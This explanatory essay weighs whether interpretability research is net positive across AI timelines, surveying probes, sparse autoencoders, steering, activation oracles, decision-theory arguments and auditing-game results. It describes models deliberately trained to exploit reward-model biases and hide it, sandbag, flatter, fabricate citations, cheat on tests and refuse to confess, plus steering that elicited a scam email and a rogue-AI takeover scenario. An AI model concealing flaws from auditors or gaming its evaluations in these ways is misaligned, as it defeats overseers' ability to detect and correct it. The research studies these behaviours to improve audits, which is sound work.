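# Is interpretability research net positive under every AI timeline and takeoff scenario?

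## What interpretability research does and why its effect is disputed

Interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by examining the computation inside it. Its best-known part, mechanistic interpretability, tries to identify the algorithms a network has learned. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) sets a practical standard for success, under which researchers understand a network's decision-making when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it will do, even on inputs nobody has tried, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling the network more precisely or designing a better one.

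Interpretability research exists because nobody writes a neural network's rules by hand. Developers design a training process that produces the rules, sometimes ones no engineer would have chosen. For example, researchers analyzed a small network that had learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) and found that it used a Fourier transform, a decomposition into waves, where a person would carry digits.

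Many people who worry about disasters from advanced AI expect interpretability research to be useful whether powerful AI comes soon or late, suddenly or gradually. Others think it could do harm. Sharkey and colleagues count better-designed networks among its goals, but such networks are also more capable, and not everyone wants more capable AI sooner.

### Inside a network

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. Its weights are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed afterwards; a large language model has billions of them. Its activations are the numbers it computes for each input. Each layer of the network computes new activations from those of the layer before. Most language models are transformers, which take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Attention layers move information between tokens. Other layers, called MLPs, process the information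 at each token using many neurons, which are units that each have a single number as their activation.

Anyone who has the weights can read all of these numbers, but they are unlabeled. In language models, one neuron typically responds to many unrelated things, so researchers mostly can't interpret the numbers by finding out what each neuron responds to.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features (properties of the input that it tracks) than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced superposition in a tiny network that had to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were present in most inputs, but began to store extra ones in overlapping directions when each feature was rare. It compresses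 an input x to h = Wx and reconstructs it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where W holds one direction per feature, b is a constant offset, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero.

A small calculation shows why rarity matters. Five features can be represented by five arrows of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. When one feature is on at strength 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 although they are absent, and the two far arrows read −0.81. An offset of −0.31 followed by the ReLU removes all four false readings and leaves the true one at 0.69. When two features that are not neighbours are on, the arrow between them reads 0.62 and the two true ones read only 0.19 each, so only the false reading remains after the offset. If features seldom occur together, such errors are rare, and the network can represent three more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues call it very unclear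 how far results from toy networks carry over to real ones, but most of the tools below are based on the assumption that something like this picture holds.

### The main tools

The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict one property from a network's activations. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran nearly 40,000 place names through Llama-2, a family of open language models, and fitted a linear formula that turned the activations at each name's last token into latitude and longitude. For the largest model, the formula accounted for about 91% of the variation in location among names not used in the fitting.

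A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses a map. The network might only track which country a place is in, and the probe could then learn a latitude for each country itself. Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this by leaving whole countries out of the fitting. The probe then put the missing places in roughly the right direction but in the wrong spot, which they took as weak evidence that the model does represent space. Probes need little extra compute, since the network computes its activations anyway, and Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google DeepMind runs them in live versions of its Gemini model to catch misuse. Probes that detect lying are especially appealing for safety, and Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained probes to tell a model's deceptive arguments from its honest ones.

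A probe finds only what researchers choose to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder can find features that nobody specified in advance. It is an auxiliary network that represents each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a very long list, then rebuilds the original activations from those features. It is trained to rebuild them accurately while using few features at once, so it has to find patterns that recur. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is active and give it a name. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic compared the result to a dictionary, with neurons as the letters and features as the words. One feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. Others responded to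 bugs in computer code or to conversations about keeping secrets. The list was far from complete, and Anthropic estimated that finding every feature with the same technique would take far more computing power than training the model had.

Circuit tracing tries to show how features work together, which a list of features does not. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a more readable stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which labelled features replace the MLP neurons, and graphed which features drive which others on a given prompt. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer, alongside a more direct route. Because the graph describes the stand-in, it is only a hypothesis about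 the real model. To test it, they suppressed the Texas features in the real model and activated those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is about as clear as the evidence in this field gets, but it comes from a selected sample. The method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The swap from Texas to California is an example of steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs to change what it does. The best-known demonstration was a version of Claude that Anthropic put online for 24 hours with the bridge feature turned far up. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, if a user asked how to spend ten dollars, the model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic had not told the model to play a role or retrained it on texts about bridges. Steering also provides causal evidence that a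 probe lacks, because if turning a feature up changes the model's behaviour, the feature influences that behaviour and is not merely correlated with it.

### What people hope the tools will do

Developers mostly test AI models by observing their behaviour, which works badly when a model behaves well because it is being tested. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares such testing to asking people whether they are terrorists, where the answers may be informative but shouldn't be relied on. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he hopes for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reveal tendencies to lie or seek power even if they never show in behaviour. He wants developers to avoid training models to pass the scan, because they would then learn nothing from a pass.

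Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, collected 19 arguments for how the research might reduce existential risk in *A longlist of theories of impact for interpretability* (2022). He said he wrote it in a few hours, but it is still a good record of the arguments people in the field were making at the time. One was that developers could audit a finished model and release it only if it looked safe. Others were that rival laboratories could inspect each other's systems and so trust each other more, and that catching a model plotting could persuade sceptics that the danger was real. A small discussion group rated the arguments and ranked a general speed-up of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) first. Auditing a finished model came third, and the group disagreed about it more than about any other highly rated argument.

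Nanda himself liked auditing, and his reason is still a large part of the case for it. Training rewards a model for its outputs and gives it no feedback on how its internal states look from outside, so even a very skilled deceiver might not know how to hide its thoughts. He compared this to having to fool aliens who could read his mind. A commenter on his list replied that, for a very capable AI, the mind-readers would be more like five-year-olds.

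Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, raised a different doubt in the same thread. He argued that a model that passes an audit would have been fine without it, and that if the audit finds something terrible, the careful laboratory holds back while a less careful one releases its own model. An audit therefore helps only if the finding persuades others or the laboratory can fix the problem. A year later, Shah added that he had undersold auditing, since rivals may feel less need to race a laboratory that they know audits deeply. Both points concern what people do with a result, as does most of the dispute over interpretability.

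### Timelines, takeoff and the safe bet

A timeline is the time left until AI can do most cognitive work, including AI research. People with short timelines expect this within a few years, while those with long timelines expect it to take decades. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. A fast takeoff lasts weeks or months, and a slow one lasts years. Either kind of takeoff could follow a short or long timeline. For example, human-level AI could arrive in thirty years and become far more capable within a month, or it could arrive next year and improve gradually for a decade.

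Most plans for making AI safe fit only some of these cases. A treaty that takes fifteen years to negotiate, for example, is no use on a short timeline. Interpretability seems to be an exception, because one can make a hopeful argument for it in each case. If timelines are long, the young science has decades to mature. If they are short, even crude tools catch some problems that behavioural tests miss. A slow takeoff lets developers inspect successive generations of models and learn from their mistakes. A fast takeoff leaves so little time to learn from models' behaviour that inspecting their internals may be the only way to get a warning.

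Amodei argued in 2025 that interpretability research should move faster. He thought AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as early as 2026 or 2027, and he bet on a reliable scan of AI models within five to ten years. On those figures, the scan could easily come too late. He argued that partial progress would still help, since each advance lets people see a little more. He described faster interpretability research, along with two policy proposals, as having "few meaningful downsides". Nanda makes a similar point more bluntly in his list, half in jest: "In what world is 'actually understanding how our black box systems work' not helpful?"

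A lone decision-maker who learns something can at worst ignore it, but published research has many readers, who compete with one another and want different things, so the total effect of doing the research could be good or bad. Its insights may speed up AI capabilities progress. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) lists several findings that led to better models, though it counts them in the field's favour. Clean results may be used to justify unsafe releases, for instance if a laboratory trains a model until interpretability tools no longer show a warning and then ships it. The tools may also help attackers. Steering got Claude to draft a scam email that it would normally refuse to write, although Anthropic points out that anyone with the weights has simpler ways to remove a model's safeguards.

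### Three questions in one

People debating whether interpretability research is good often conflate three questions. The first is whether the world is better off with the field than it would have been without it. The second is whether one more researcher makes things better or worse, given everyone already working on it. The third is whether interpretability is a better use of that researcher's time than whatever they would otherwise do.

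The answers can differ. If the field's early discoveries are already in everyone's model designs, that harm is done, and a newcomer who builds better tests for deception does good even if the field as a whole has not. Conversely, a field that does good overall may attract a recruit who spends a career on findings that make training cheaper. The safe-bet claim, taken literally, answers the first question and perhaps the second, but people who use it to choose a job need an answer to the third.

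That last question came up in the debate over *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a 2023 critique. A commenter under the post argued that someone who wants a principled understanding of deep learning will probably get further by working on the theory directly than by hoping for it as a by-product of interpretability. Another complaint in the debate was that too much effort goes to alignment in general when misuse and gross negligence could soon cause disasters. Potts, who is fond of the field, says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely on massive behavioural testing in the near term and invest seriously in interpretability for when those tests start to fail. A laboratory can fund both at once, but for a researcher choosing one job, the answer depends on how soon the tests start to fail.

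## What it means to call research robustly positive

People who call interpretability research a safe bet think its total effect is good compared with not doing it, and that this doesn't depend on any particular guess about the future. At least three different claims fit that description, and the same research can satisfy one but not another.

### Three criteria

Suppose there are only two scenarios, a short timeline and a long one, and call the probability of the short one p. A research programme does 3 units of good if the timeline is long, because people have time to use its findings. If the timeline is short, it does 1 unit of harm, because it mostly helps developers build powerful AI sooner. With these made-up numbers, the programme's expected effect is the average of the two effects, weighted by their probabilities:

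3(1 − p) − p = 3 − 4p

The most lenient criterion requires research to be positive in expectation under one assignment of probabilities. Someone who thinks the two timelines equally likely sets p to 0.5 and gets an expected value of +1, so the programme passes. The most demanding criterion requires research to be positive in every scenario. The programme would fail this criterion even if the short timeline had only a one-in-a-million chance of happening.

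An intermediate criterion is for people who can't honestly name a single value for p. Someone might think that any value from 0.3 to 0.6 is reasonable and that picking one would be arbitrary. Philosophers call such beliefs imprecise probabilities and represent them with a set of probability assignments. Under this criterion, research must be positive in expectation under every assignment in the set. For values from 0.3 to 0.6, the expected effect runs from +1.8 down to +0.6, so the programme passes, even though it does harm in one of the two scenarios. For someone whose range extends to 0.9, the expected effect falls as low as −0.6 and the programme fails, even though it passes at 0.5. The sign changes at 0.75, so two people can disagree about whether the programme is robustly positive only because they disagree about where the reasonable range ends.

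Requiring agreement across the whole set applies the maximality rule, under which one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every assignment. If neither option meets that condition, the rule permits both. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with limited resources. In *Maximal Cluelessness*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues that many of their priority rankings are in tension with the rule, because the indirect effects of our actions matter so much and are so hard to make out.

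Requiring good results in every scenario has a different weakness, because whether a programme passes depends on how finely one divides the future. Suppose a second programme does 1 unit of good on either timeline, so it passes. Now split the short timeline into two equally likely cases. In one, the leading laboratory is careful and the programme does 4 units of good. In the other, the laboratory is reckless and the programme does 2 units of harm. The average is still +1, but the programme now fails. If the scenarios are fine enough, nearly everything fails, including seat belts, which occasionally trap someone in a burning car. A claim that interpretability is good in every scenario therefore means little until one lists the scenarios, and "good in a scenario" has to mean good on average within it.

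### When expected value becomes an interval

The example assumed that people know how much good or harm research does in each scenario. Anthony DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that people know far too little about effects on the long-run future to assume this. He calls the problem unawareness, because there are outcomes nobody has thought of and people conceive of the others only coarsely. His argument concerns impartial altruists, who want to improve the total value of the future for everyone, wherever and whenever they live.

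The argument starts from a list of hypotheses about how the future might go, such as "misaligned superintelligence takes over", where an AI far more capable than humans pursues goals its developers didn't intend. DiGiovanni adds a catch-all hypothesis for everything nobody has thought of.

Each hypothesis is coarse, because it covers many possible worlds that differ in value. A misaligned superintelligence might turn everything within reach into paperclips, or it might leave humans 1% of the space and turn the rest into paperclips. DiGiovanni gives each of these more specific versions its own value. The evidence doesn't settle how likely each version is, so it is reasonable to give the first a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2, but also reasonable to reverse the weights. If the first world is worth 0 and the second 10, the hypothesis is worth 2 with the original weights and 8 with the reversed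 ones.

Repeating this for every hypothesis gives an action one expected value per assignment. DiGiovanni calls this set of values, which one can picture as an interval, the action's unawareness-inclusive expected value.

Acting is better than not acting if the value of acting minus the value of not acting is positive under every assignment. If this difference is positive under some assignments and negative under others, the options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good either. The comparison depends on the interval of differences, so two options can be comparable even if their own intervals overlap. For example, one option might range from 2 to 8 and the other from 1 to 7, with the first better by exactly 1 under every assignment.

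Incomparability is harder to resolve than a tie. If two options are exactly equal, the smallest bonus makes one of them better. But if the difference in value between them ranges from −2 to +3, a bonus of 0.1 only shifts the range to between −1.9 and +3.1, which still includes both negative and positive values. So a little more evidence in favour of an action usually doesn't settle which option is better. In DiGiovanni's view, one can't average over the interval either, because the weights would be as arbitrary as the single probability he set out to avoid.

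The argument depends on showing that the intervals are wide. One of DiGiovanni's two reasons for thinking so is that the catch-all is nearly unconstrained. Suppose a campaigner for the welfare of AI systems learns that the campaign could help a misaligned AI win human sympathy and take over. She has little basis for judging whether to expect more unpleasant surprises of this kind, or how many. The surprises people have met so far aren't a fair sample either, because those who like to act may think mostly of reasons why acting helps, while cautious people may think mostly of what could go wrong.

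His other reason is that a longer list of scenarios doesn't help enough. The number of categories grows exponentially with the number of features used to divide up the future, so people can consider only a few features, and each category still contains possibilities that nobody has thought of.

One reply is that unknown considerations are as likely to point one way as the other, so they cancel out. Robert Jones raised this in July 2026 in *AMA* (Tremlett and DiGiovanni, 2026), an online question session, in a question he posted for the AI model Claude. It described an urn in which every biased coin has a partner with the opposite bias. The philosopher James Joyce holds that someone who draws a coin from this urn should give heads a probability of exactly one half, however little they know about the coin. The question asked why unknown considerations should be treated differently. DiGiovanni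 answered that one can have general reasons to doubt the symmetry, such as biased sampling, without knowing any of the considerations.

Jones also asked which probability assignments belong in the set. DiGiovanni said nobody has a complete standard for setting probabilities, and suggested starting as if looking for a single best guess, then including all the candidates whenever the choice among them seems arbitrary. This leaves much to judgment, and under the maximality rule, adding a single assignment can change the conclusion.

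### Hitting the target and missing everything else

The usual way to choose an intervention under deep uncertainty is to pick an outcome that looks terrible, study its causes and do something that seems likely to prevent it. DiGiovanni argues that this works only if two conditions hold. The first, outcome robustness, is that changing the targeted outcome in the intended direction would be good overall. The second, implementation robustness, is that the intervention does change it in that direction, without side effects that might outweigh the benefit.

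His worked example is AI control, which tries to keep AI systems from doing serious damage even if they are misaligned. He sorts the long-run future into four outcomes. In the first three, rogue AIs, fairly benevolent humans or fairly malevolent humans lock in their values and colonise space, and the fourth covers everything else. The effect of control work is then the sum, over the four outcomes, of the change in each outcome's probability multiplied by its value:

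ΔV = Δp(rogue)·V(rogue) + Δp(benevolent)·V(benevolent) + Δp(malevolent)·V(malevolent) + Δp(other)·V(other)

In one set of estimates, control work makes the rogue outcome 2 percentage points less likely. Of that probability, 1 point goes to the benevolent outcome, 0.9 to "other" and 0.1 to the malevolent outcome. DiGiovanni supposes values of 0.7 for rogue, 2 for benevolent, −0.2 for malevolent and 0 for other, so the work raises expected value by 0.0058. But if he lowers only the value of the benevolent outcome, to 0.2, the work reduces expected value by 0.0122. Outcome robustness then fails, because the work still shifts the probabilities as its supporters intend but that shift is no longer an improvement.

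Implementation robustness can fail in two ways, and he gives a pair of estimates for each. In the first pair, control work lowers the probability of the rogue outcome by half a percentage point in one estimate and raises it by half a point in the other, as it might if companies became complacent. The total falls from +0.0005 to −0.0045. In the second pair, the work lowers that probability by 0.2 percentage points in both estimates. If all of the 0.2 points go to the benevolent outcome, the total is +0.0010. If four fifths go to "other", which might include a war between great powers with new weapons, the total is −0.0003.

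DiGiovanni says that he made up the numbers and that nobody has grounds for narrower ranges. His example shows how easily the sign can flip within his ranges, but it doesn't show that the ranges are reasonable. For example, he allows that control work might raise the probability of the rogue outcome by up to 1 percentage point. Someone who has studied how companies use safety measures might rule out an increase that large, which would eliminate some of the flips.

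The three threats to interpretability research all concern implementation, because each could be real even if avoiding an AI catastrophe is worthwhile. False assurance moves the target in the wrong direction, much as complacency does in DiGiovanni's example. Capability spillover leaves less time for all other safety work, and misuse becomes more likely if interpretability tools help attackers. Evidence can bear on all three threats, but it is much harder to imagine evidence about whether, over billions of years, a future that humans control would be better than one that AIs control.

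### Positive and better are different things

DiGiovanni points out that an intervention that is robustly positive, meaning better than inaction under every assignment in the set, need not be better than one that is not. Suppose interpretability research does between 1 and 2 units of good, depending on the assignment, while campaigning for a pause in AI development does anything from 3 units of harm to 10 units of good. Only the research is robustly positive. But the campaign is far better under some assignments and worse under others, so the two are incomparable, and the maximality rule gives no reason to choose the research. So even if interpretability research is robustly positive, it does not follow that a researcher should choose it over another job.

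Research can be robustly positive even when hiring someone to do it isn't, because the hire may displace other valuable work. If an interpretability team hires someone who would otherwise have worked on the campaign, the world loses 10 units of good and gains at most 2 under the assignment most favourable to the campaign. This is true even though the campaign itself isn't robustly positive.

### Replies to the unawareness argument

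The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill accept a narrower range of reasonable probabilities than DiGiovanni does. In a 2021 passage that DiGiovanni quotes, they doubt that any reasonable set of probability assignments includes even one under which work to reduce AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. That is one life per $100,000, still well above zero, so on their view the work has a positive expected effect under every reasonable assignment. DiGiovanni replies that they greatly understate how badly such work could backfire. Even if Greaves and MacAskill are right, their claim is about AI risk work in general, and particular kinds of it could still do harm.

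DiGiovanni holds that people have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their view of an intervention, and should expect more such reversals. One of his examples is early campaigning about the dangers of AI, which may have helped inspire the founding of companies that build it. Ben West challenged this historical evidence in the July 2026 question session, answering that people had known about the risk for years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "attention hazard" in 2011, and in 2015 someone at a conference told West that an early AI safety organisation was doing more harm than good for this reason. If the campaigners were wrong, they had misjudged a risk they knew about. West added that effective altruists used to search eagerly for new considerations that would change everything, and that their discussions now are mostly more precise versions of those they had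 in 2016.

DiGiovanni replied that many of these cases still count as unawareness. People knew roughly that their work might backfire, but they gave the risk too little weight because they hadn't pictured the specific ways it could happen. This makes unawareness a very broad category, since almost any misjudged risk fits that description. West's position is stronger on interpretability, because people have already named all three threats and mostly disagree about how large they are. But known risks alone can keep research from being robustly positive. If reasonable people can't agree on whether the harms outweigh the benefits, some reasonable assignments make the research net positive and others make it net negative.

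Mal Graham, another participant, argued that a young movement's record is weak evidence about effects on the far future, and that people should look at what happened over a thousand years. She gave the example of gunpowder, which alchemists discovered while looking for eternal life. West agreed that effective altruists' failure to find past reversals doesn't rule out future ones.

In August 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for critiques of the argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that it drew 76 essays and that the three judges didn't significantly change their minds. The judges were Mogensen, the researcher Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni himself, so their verdict is only weak evidence that the critiques failed.

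Elliott Thornley won first place by showing that the maximality rule can justify some preferences if one considers more than two options. Suppose the set contains two assignments. Option A is worth 10 under the first and 0 under the second, option B is worth 0 and 10, and option C is worth 3 under both. Neither A nor B beats C under both assignments, but a coin flip between A and B does, because its expected value is 5 under each. This rules out C, and Thornley suggests choosing an option that is uniquely best under at least one assignment.

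Clifton called this a neat argument but wasn't persuaded that it should guide action. He wrote that being best under one assignment is weak support for an option, since the same option may look terrible under another. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one assignment, while under another it would be much better to leave and push for a pause. Thornley's argument undermines the conclusion that nobody can ever justify such a preference. But it doesn't by itself establish that interpretability is better than inaction, because each might be best under some assignment.

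One of the two runners-up, Magnus Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026), argues against the maximality rule. Under that rule, a single assignment that favours the other option is enough to prevent a verdict, even if all the rest agree. Vinding argues that one option can instead be better than another to a degree. For example, he measures that degree by dividing the distance between the midpoints of the two options' intervals by the sum of their half-widths. An option that ranges from −1 to 1 then beats one that ranges from −2 to 0 with a score of 0.5.

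Clifton objected that this score can change sign when one adds consequences that are the same whichever option one chooses. Vinding himself gave a numerical example. Across four assignments, A is worth 1, −1, −1 and −1, while B is worth 0, 0, 0 and −2, which gives the intervals just described. Adding a background event worth −1, −1, 1 and 1 makes A range from −2 to 0 and B from −1 to 1, so B comes out ahead even though the choice does not affect the event. Vinding replied that such a flip might be acceptable, since the background does change the range of total outcomes, and that other graded measures might avoid it.

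DiGiovanni had some sympathy for the attack on maximality, but he thought the same problem would recur at the next level. When he weighs everything an action might do, he sees no reason to think the top of the interval is further from zero than the bottom, so he can't say whether the score should be positive or negative. The two also disagreed about doing research and saving resources for later, which Vinding considers among the most plausible strategies. DiGiovanni thinks any such strategy will have large side effects that people understand only coarsely. Vinding agrees, but says this weakens the case for a strategy without destroying it. Vinding's position is closer to how people choose research in practice, and it would allow someone to call interpretability probably good while admitting that a few reasonable assignments don't support that conclusion.

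The other runner-up, who writes as Impartial Partially, keeps DiGiovanni's standards for total consequences but counts the consequences for only some people. The essay defends a form of "bracketing", or setting aside effects we are clueless about. We consider each person separately, ignore those for whom the balance of effects is unclear, and act on behalf of the rest. DiGiovanni said the essay made him more favourable to this version of bracketing, but he doubts it will help anyone choose. Even a donation to prevent malaria seems likely to benefit some people in the far future and harm others, and we remain clueless about how those effects balance.

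Other critics think the conclusion is too drastic to act on. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026) compares the argument to radical scepticism about the external world, which people reasonably reject even though they can't refute it to a sceptic's satisfaction. In *A case for ignoring unawareness* (2026), Toby Crisford reasons that if the argument is right, impartial altruists have no reason to choose one action over another, so they lose nothing by assuming it is wrong. Crisford acknowledges DiGiovanni's answer that other reasons to act, such as honesty and compassion, could guide people if impartial altruism can't.

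Even if the unawareness argument succeeds, it isn't a reason to oppose interpretability in particular, because it applies equally to AI control, campaigning for a pause and persuading researchers to leave the field. Someone who accepts the argument can't call interpretability either robustly positive or harmful for the long-run future.

### A narrower measure

From here on, an effect is good if it lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe and bad if it raises it. A catastrophe is an event in which AI systems, acting on their own or misused by people, kill or permanently disempower a large part of humanity. The probability of catastrophe is a much narrower measure than the total value of the future, and evidence about today's models, companies and attackers bears on it more directly.

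Anyone who uses the narrower measure assumes outcome robustness. In DiGiovanni's first set of estimates, control work makes the rogue outcome 2 points less likely whether a future under benevolent humans is worth 2 or 0.2, so the measure gives the same result. It also leaves out what happens instead of the catastrophe. If a war with new weapons becomes more likely as an AI takeover becomes less likely, the work still counts as a success unless AI causes the war.

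The measure also excludes frauds and break-ins that fall short of catastrophe, although people may care about them a great deal. It excludes the benefits of getting powerful AI sooner, too. If interpretability research speeds up AI progress, some patients might get a treatment years earlier, but the measure includes only the added danger. Someone who gives those patients enough weight could accept every estimate of the danger and still think the faster progress worthwhile.

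## How much safety interpretability has delivered

No experiment shows how far interpretability research lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe. Researchers can measure how often an auditor finds a flaw planted in a model. They can also compare white-box methods, which read or change the model's activations, with black-box methods, which use only its inputs and outputs. This comparison matters more than the success rate, because a white-box tool hasn't made anyone safer if an hour of conversation with the model reveals the same flaw.

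### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and other groups try to find it without being told what it is. Anthropic ran the best-known game in 2025. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic made the model. Anthropic first trained it on invented documents about a study of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to the documents, all reward models share 52 odd preferences, such as liking chocolate in recipes and disliking advice to see a doctor. Anthropic then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal this. The hidden flaw was the model's aim of scoring well by exploiting reward models' mistakes.

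Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found it. The fourth team could only converse with the model, while the others also had its weights and training data. This may not be a win for interpretability, because anyone with the training data can search it for the invented study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that earlier successes on this task depended crucially on the data. When AI agents later played the game, a sparse autoencoder helped them only if its own training text included the invented documents. The autoencoder may have worked mainly as an indirect way to search for incriminating text.

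In another 2025 game, the hidden flaw was sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models. Better methods are therefore needed, but this result doesn't establish that white-box tools are good enough.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a game for an AI investigator, because people can't replay a game once they know the answer. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some copies learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each copy not to confess, which gave 56 models. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times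 with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0%. It had a second AI model write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

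White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On these targets, the investigator scored an average of 46.9% across five tools, compared with 40.2% using conversation alone. On models with the stronger training against confessing, white-box tools lowered the investigator's score by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. Steering models towards honesty did worst, at 22.3% overall, because the steered models admitted to faults they didn't have and the investigator pursued those false confessions.

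One of the 14 behaviours was scepticism towards AI regulation, which appeared only when a user mentioned specific laws. In one version of this model, two of the black-box tools found it in 15 of 16 runs, compared with 8 for a sparse autoencoder and 1 for conversation. The sparse autoencoder therefore improved on conversation but wasn't needed to find the behaviour.

Part of the trouble was that the investigator didn't always use what the tools found. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and never made the connection. A more capable investigator might get more out of the same tools, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow.

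Other features of the benchmark probably make every tool look better than it is. The investigator gets a generous ten guesses and knows there is something to find. Because every model has a planted behaviour, the success rates don't measure false alarms. The narrow training used to plant a behaviour may also leave clearer traces in the activations than a flaw that emerged on its own.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

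A detector of harmful requests has to work on requests unlike those it was trained on. People hoped sparse autoencoders would help, because a clean feature for harmful intent should carry over to new wording. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that detectors built on sparse autoencoder features did worse on unfamiliar prompts than linear probes trained on the raw activations. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

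*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reached a similar result across many classification tasks. Sparse autoencoders sometimes won on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of methods to choose from brought no consistent gain. Simple methods also exposed mislabelled data and misleading correlations about as well as sparse autoencoder features, which had at first seemed good at this. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers complain that most earlier studies judged sparse autoencoders by measures that aren't useful in themselves, such as how accurately they rebuild activations. They leave open that a future version could prove useful.

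These results favour probes, which need little compute, over a tool that needs much more. Both tools read activations, so the comparison doesn't settle whether either beats a classifier that reads only the prompt. Probes are also the clearest case of interpretability in daily use, since Google DeepMind runs them in Gemini to catch misuse. But they need labelled examples, which are easy to collect for misuse and hard for a kind of deception nobody has seen yet.

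Sheshadri and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders also gave little benefit on any type of target in AuditBench, which involves searching for things nobody has labelled. Sparse autoencoders are meant for that kind of search, so this result weakens the objection that other tests used the wrong problem.

### Turning activations into text

A newer family of methods has a language model describe activations in words. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study, trained to answer questions about activations. Researchers run the model under study on a prompt, rescale its activations, add them to the oracle's own at placeholder positions, and ask the oracle a question such as "What is the secret word?" In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples. Most were simple exercises, such as judging whether a film review was positive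 or predicting the words before or after the activations.

They then tried the oracles on models trained to keep secrets. Twenty of these models gave hints about a word, such as "moon", that they would never state. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier white-box method. Another model followed encoded instructions without revealing them, and there the oracles scored 59% against 52%. The best black-box method was to have the model write the user's next message, starting from words like "The secret is". The oracles matched or beat this method on two of the three kinds of secret and did worse on the third.

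Activation oracles did worse on AuditBench, where they were among the strongest white-box tools but still trailed the best black-box ones. In the secret-keeping tests, the researchers knew what to ask, whereas an auditor usually doesn't.

A question can also steer the oracle's answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) reports that the oracles give vague or made-up answers. They are also hard to evaluate, because an oracle may reconstruct the text the model was reading and answer from that, which anyone with the text could do. Better training made the oracles more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable.

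Natural language autoencoders avoid the question. A first model, the verbalizer, describes an activation in a few paragraphs, and a second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for a small error:

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the activation, z is the description and R(z) is the reconstruction. A description that leaves out something important makes the reconstruction worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their descriptions capture 60% to 80% of the variation in activations. The formula doesn't require z to be true or even readable, so they first train the verbalizer on summaries of ordinary text.

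Researchers gave the method to an AI auditor and had it examine the model from Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, this time without access to the training data. In successful runs, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the method's descriptions along the answer, and found phrases about known biases of reward models. Noqta, a technology site, puts the success rate at 12% to 15%, against under 3% for the baselines. This is probably the best evidence so far that examining a model's internals reveals something conversation doesn't, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time on a model known to be misaligned.

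Some details weaken the result further. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues revised an earlier grading scheme to credit evidence from internals, which is reasonable but favours their tool. The descriptions helped the auditor explain the odd behaviours it had found, but not find more. When the auditor could search the text from the first stage of training, it did well with search alone, and the descriptions almost distracted it.

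The method has already helped find the cause of a visible problem in a real model. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions showed that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker long before it replied. This led Anthropic to look for and find faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had been left in the original language.

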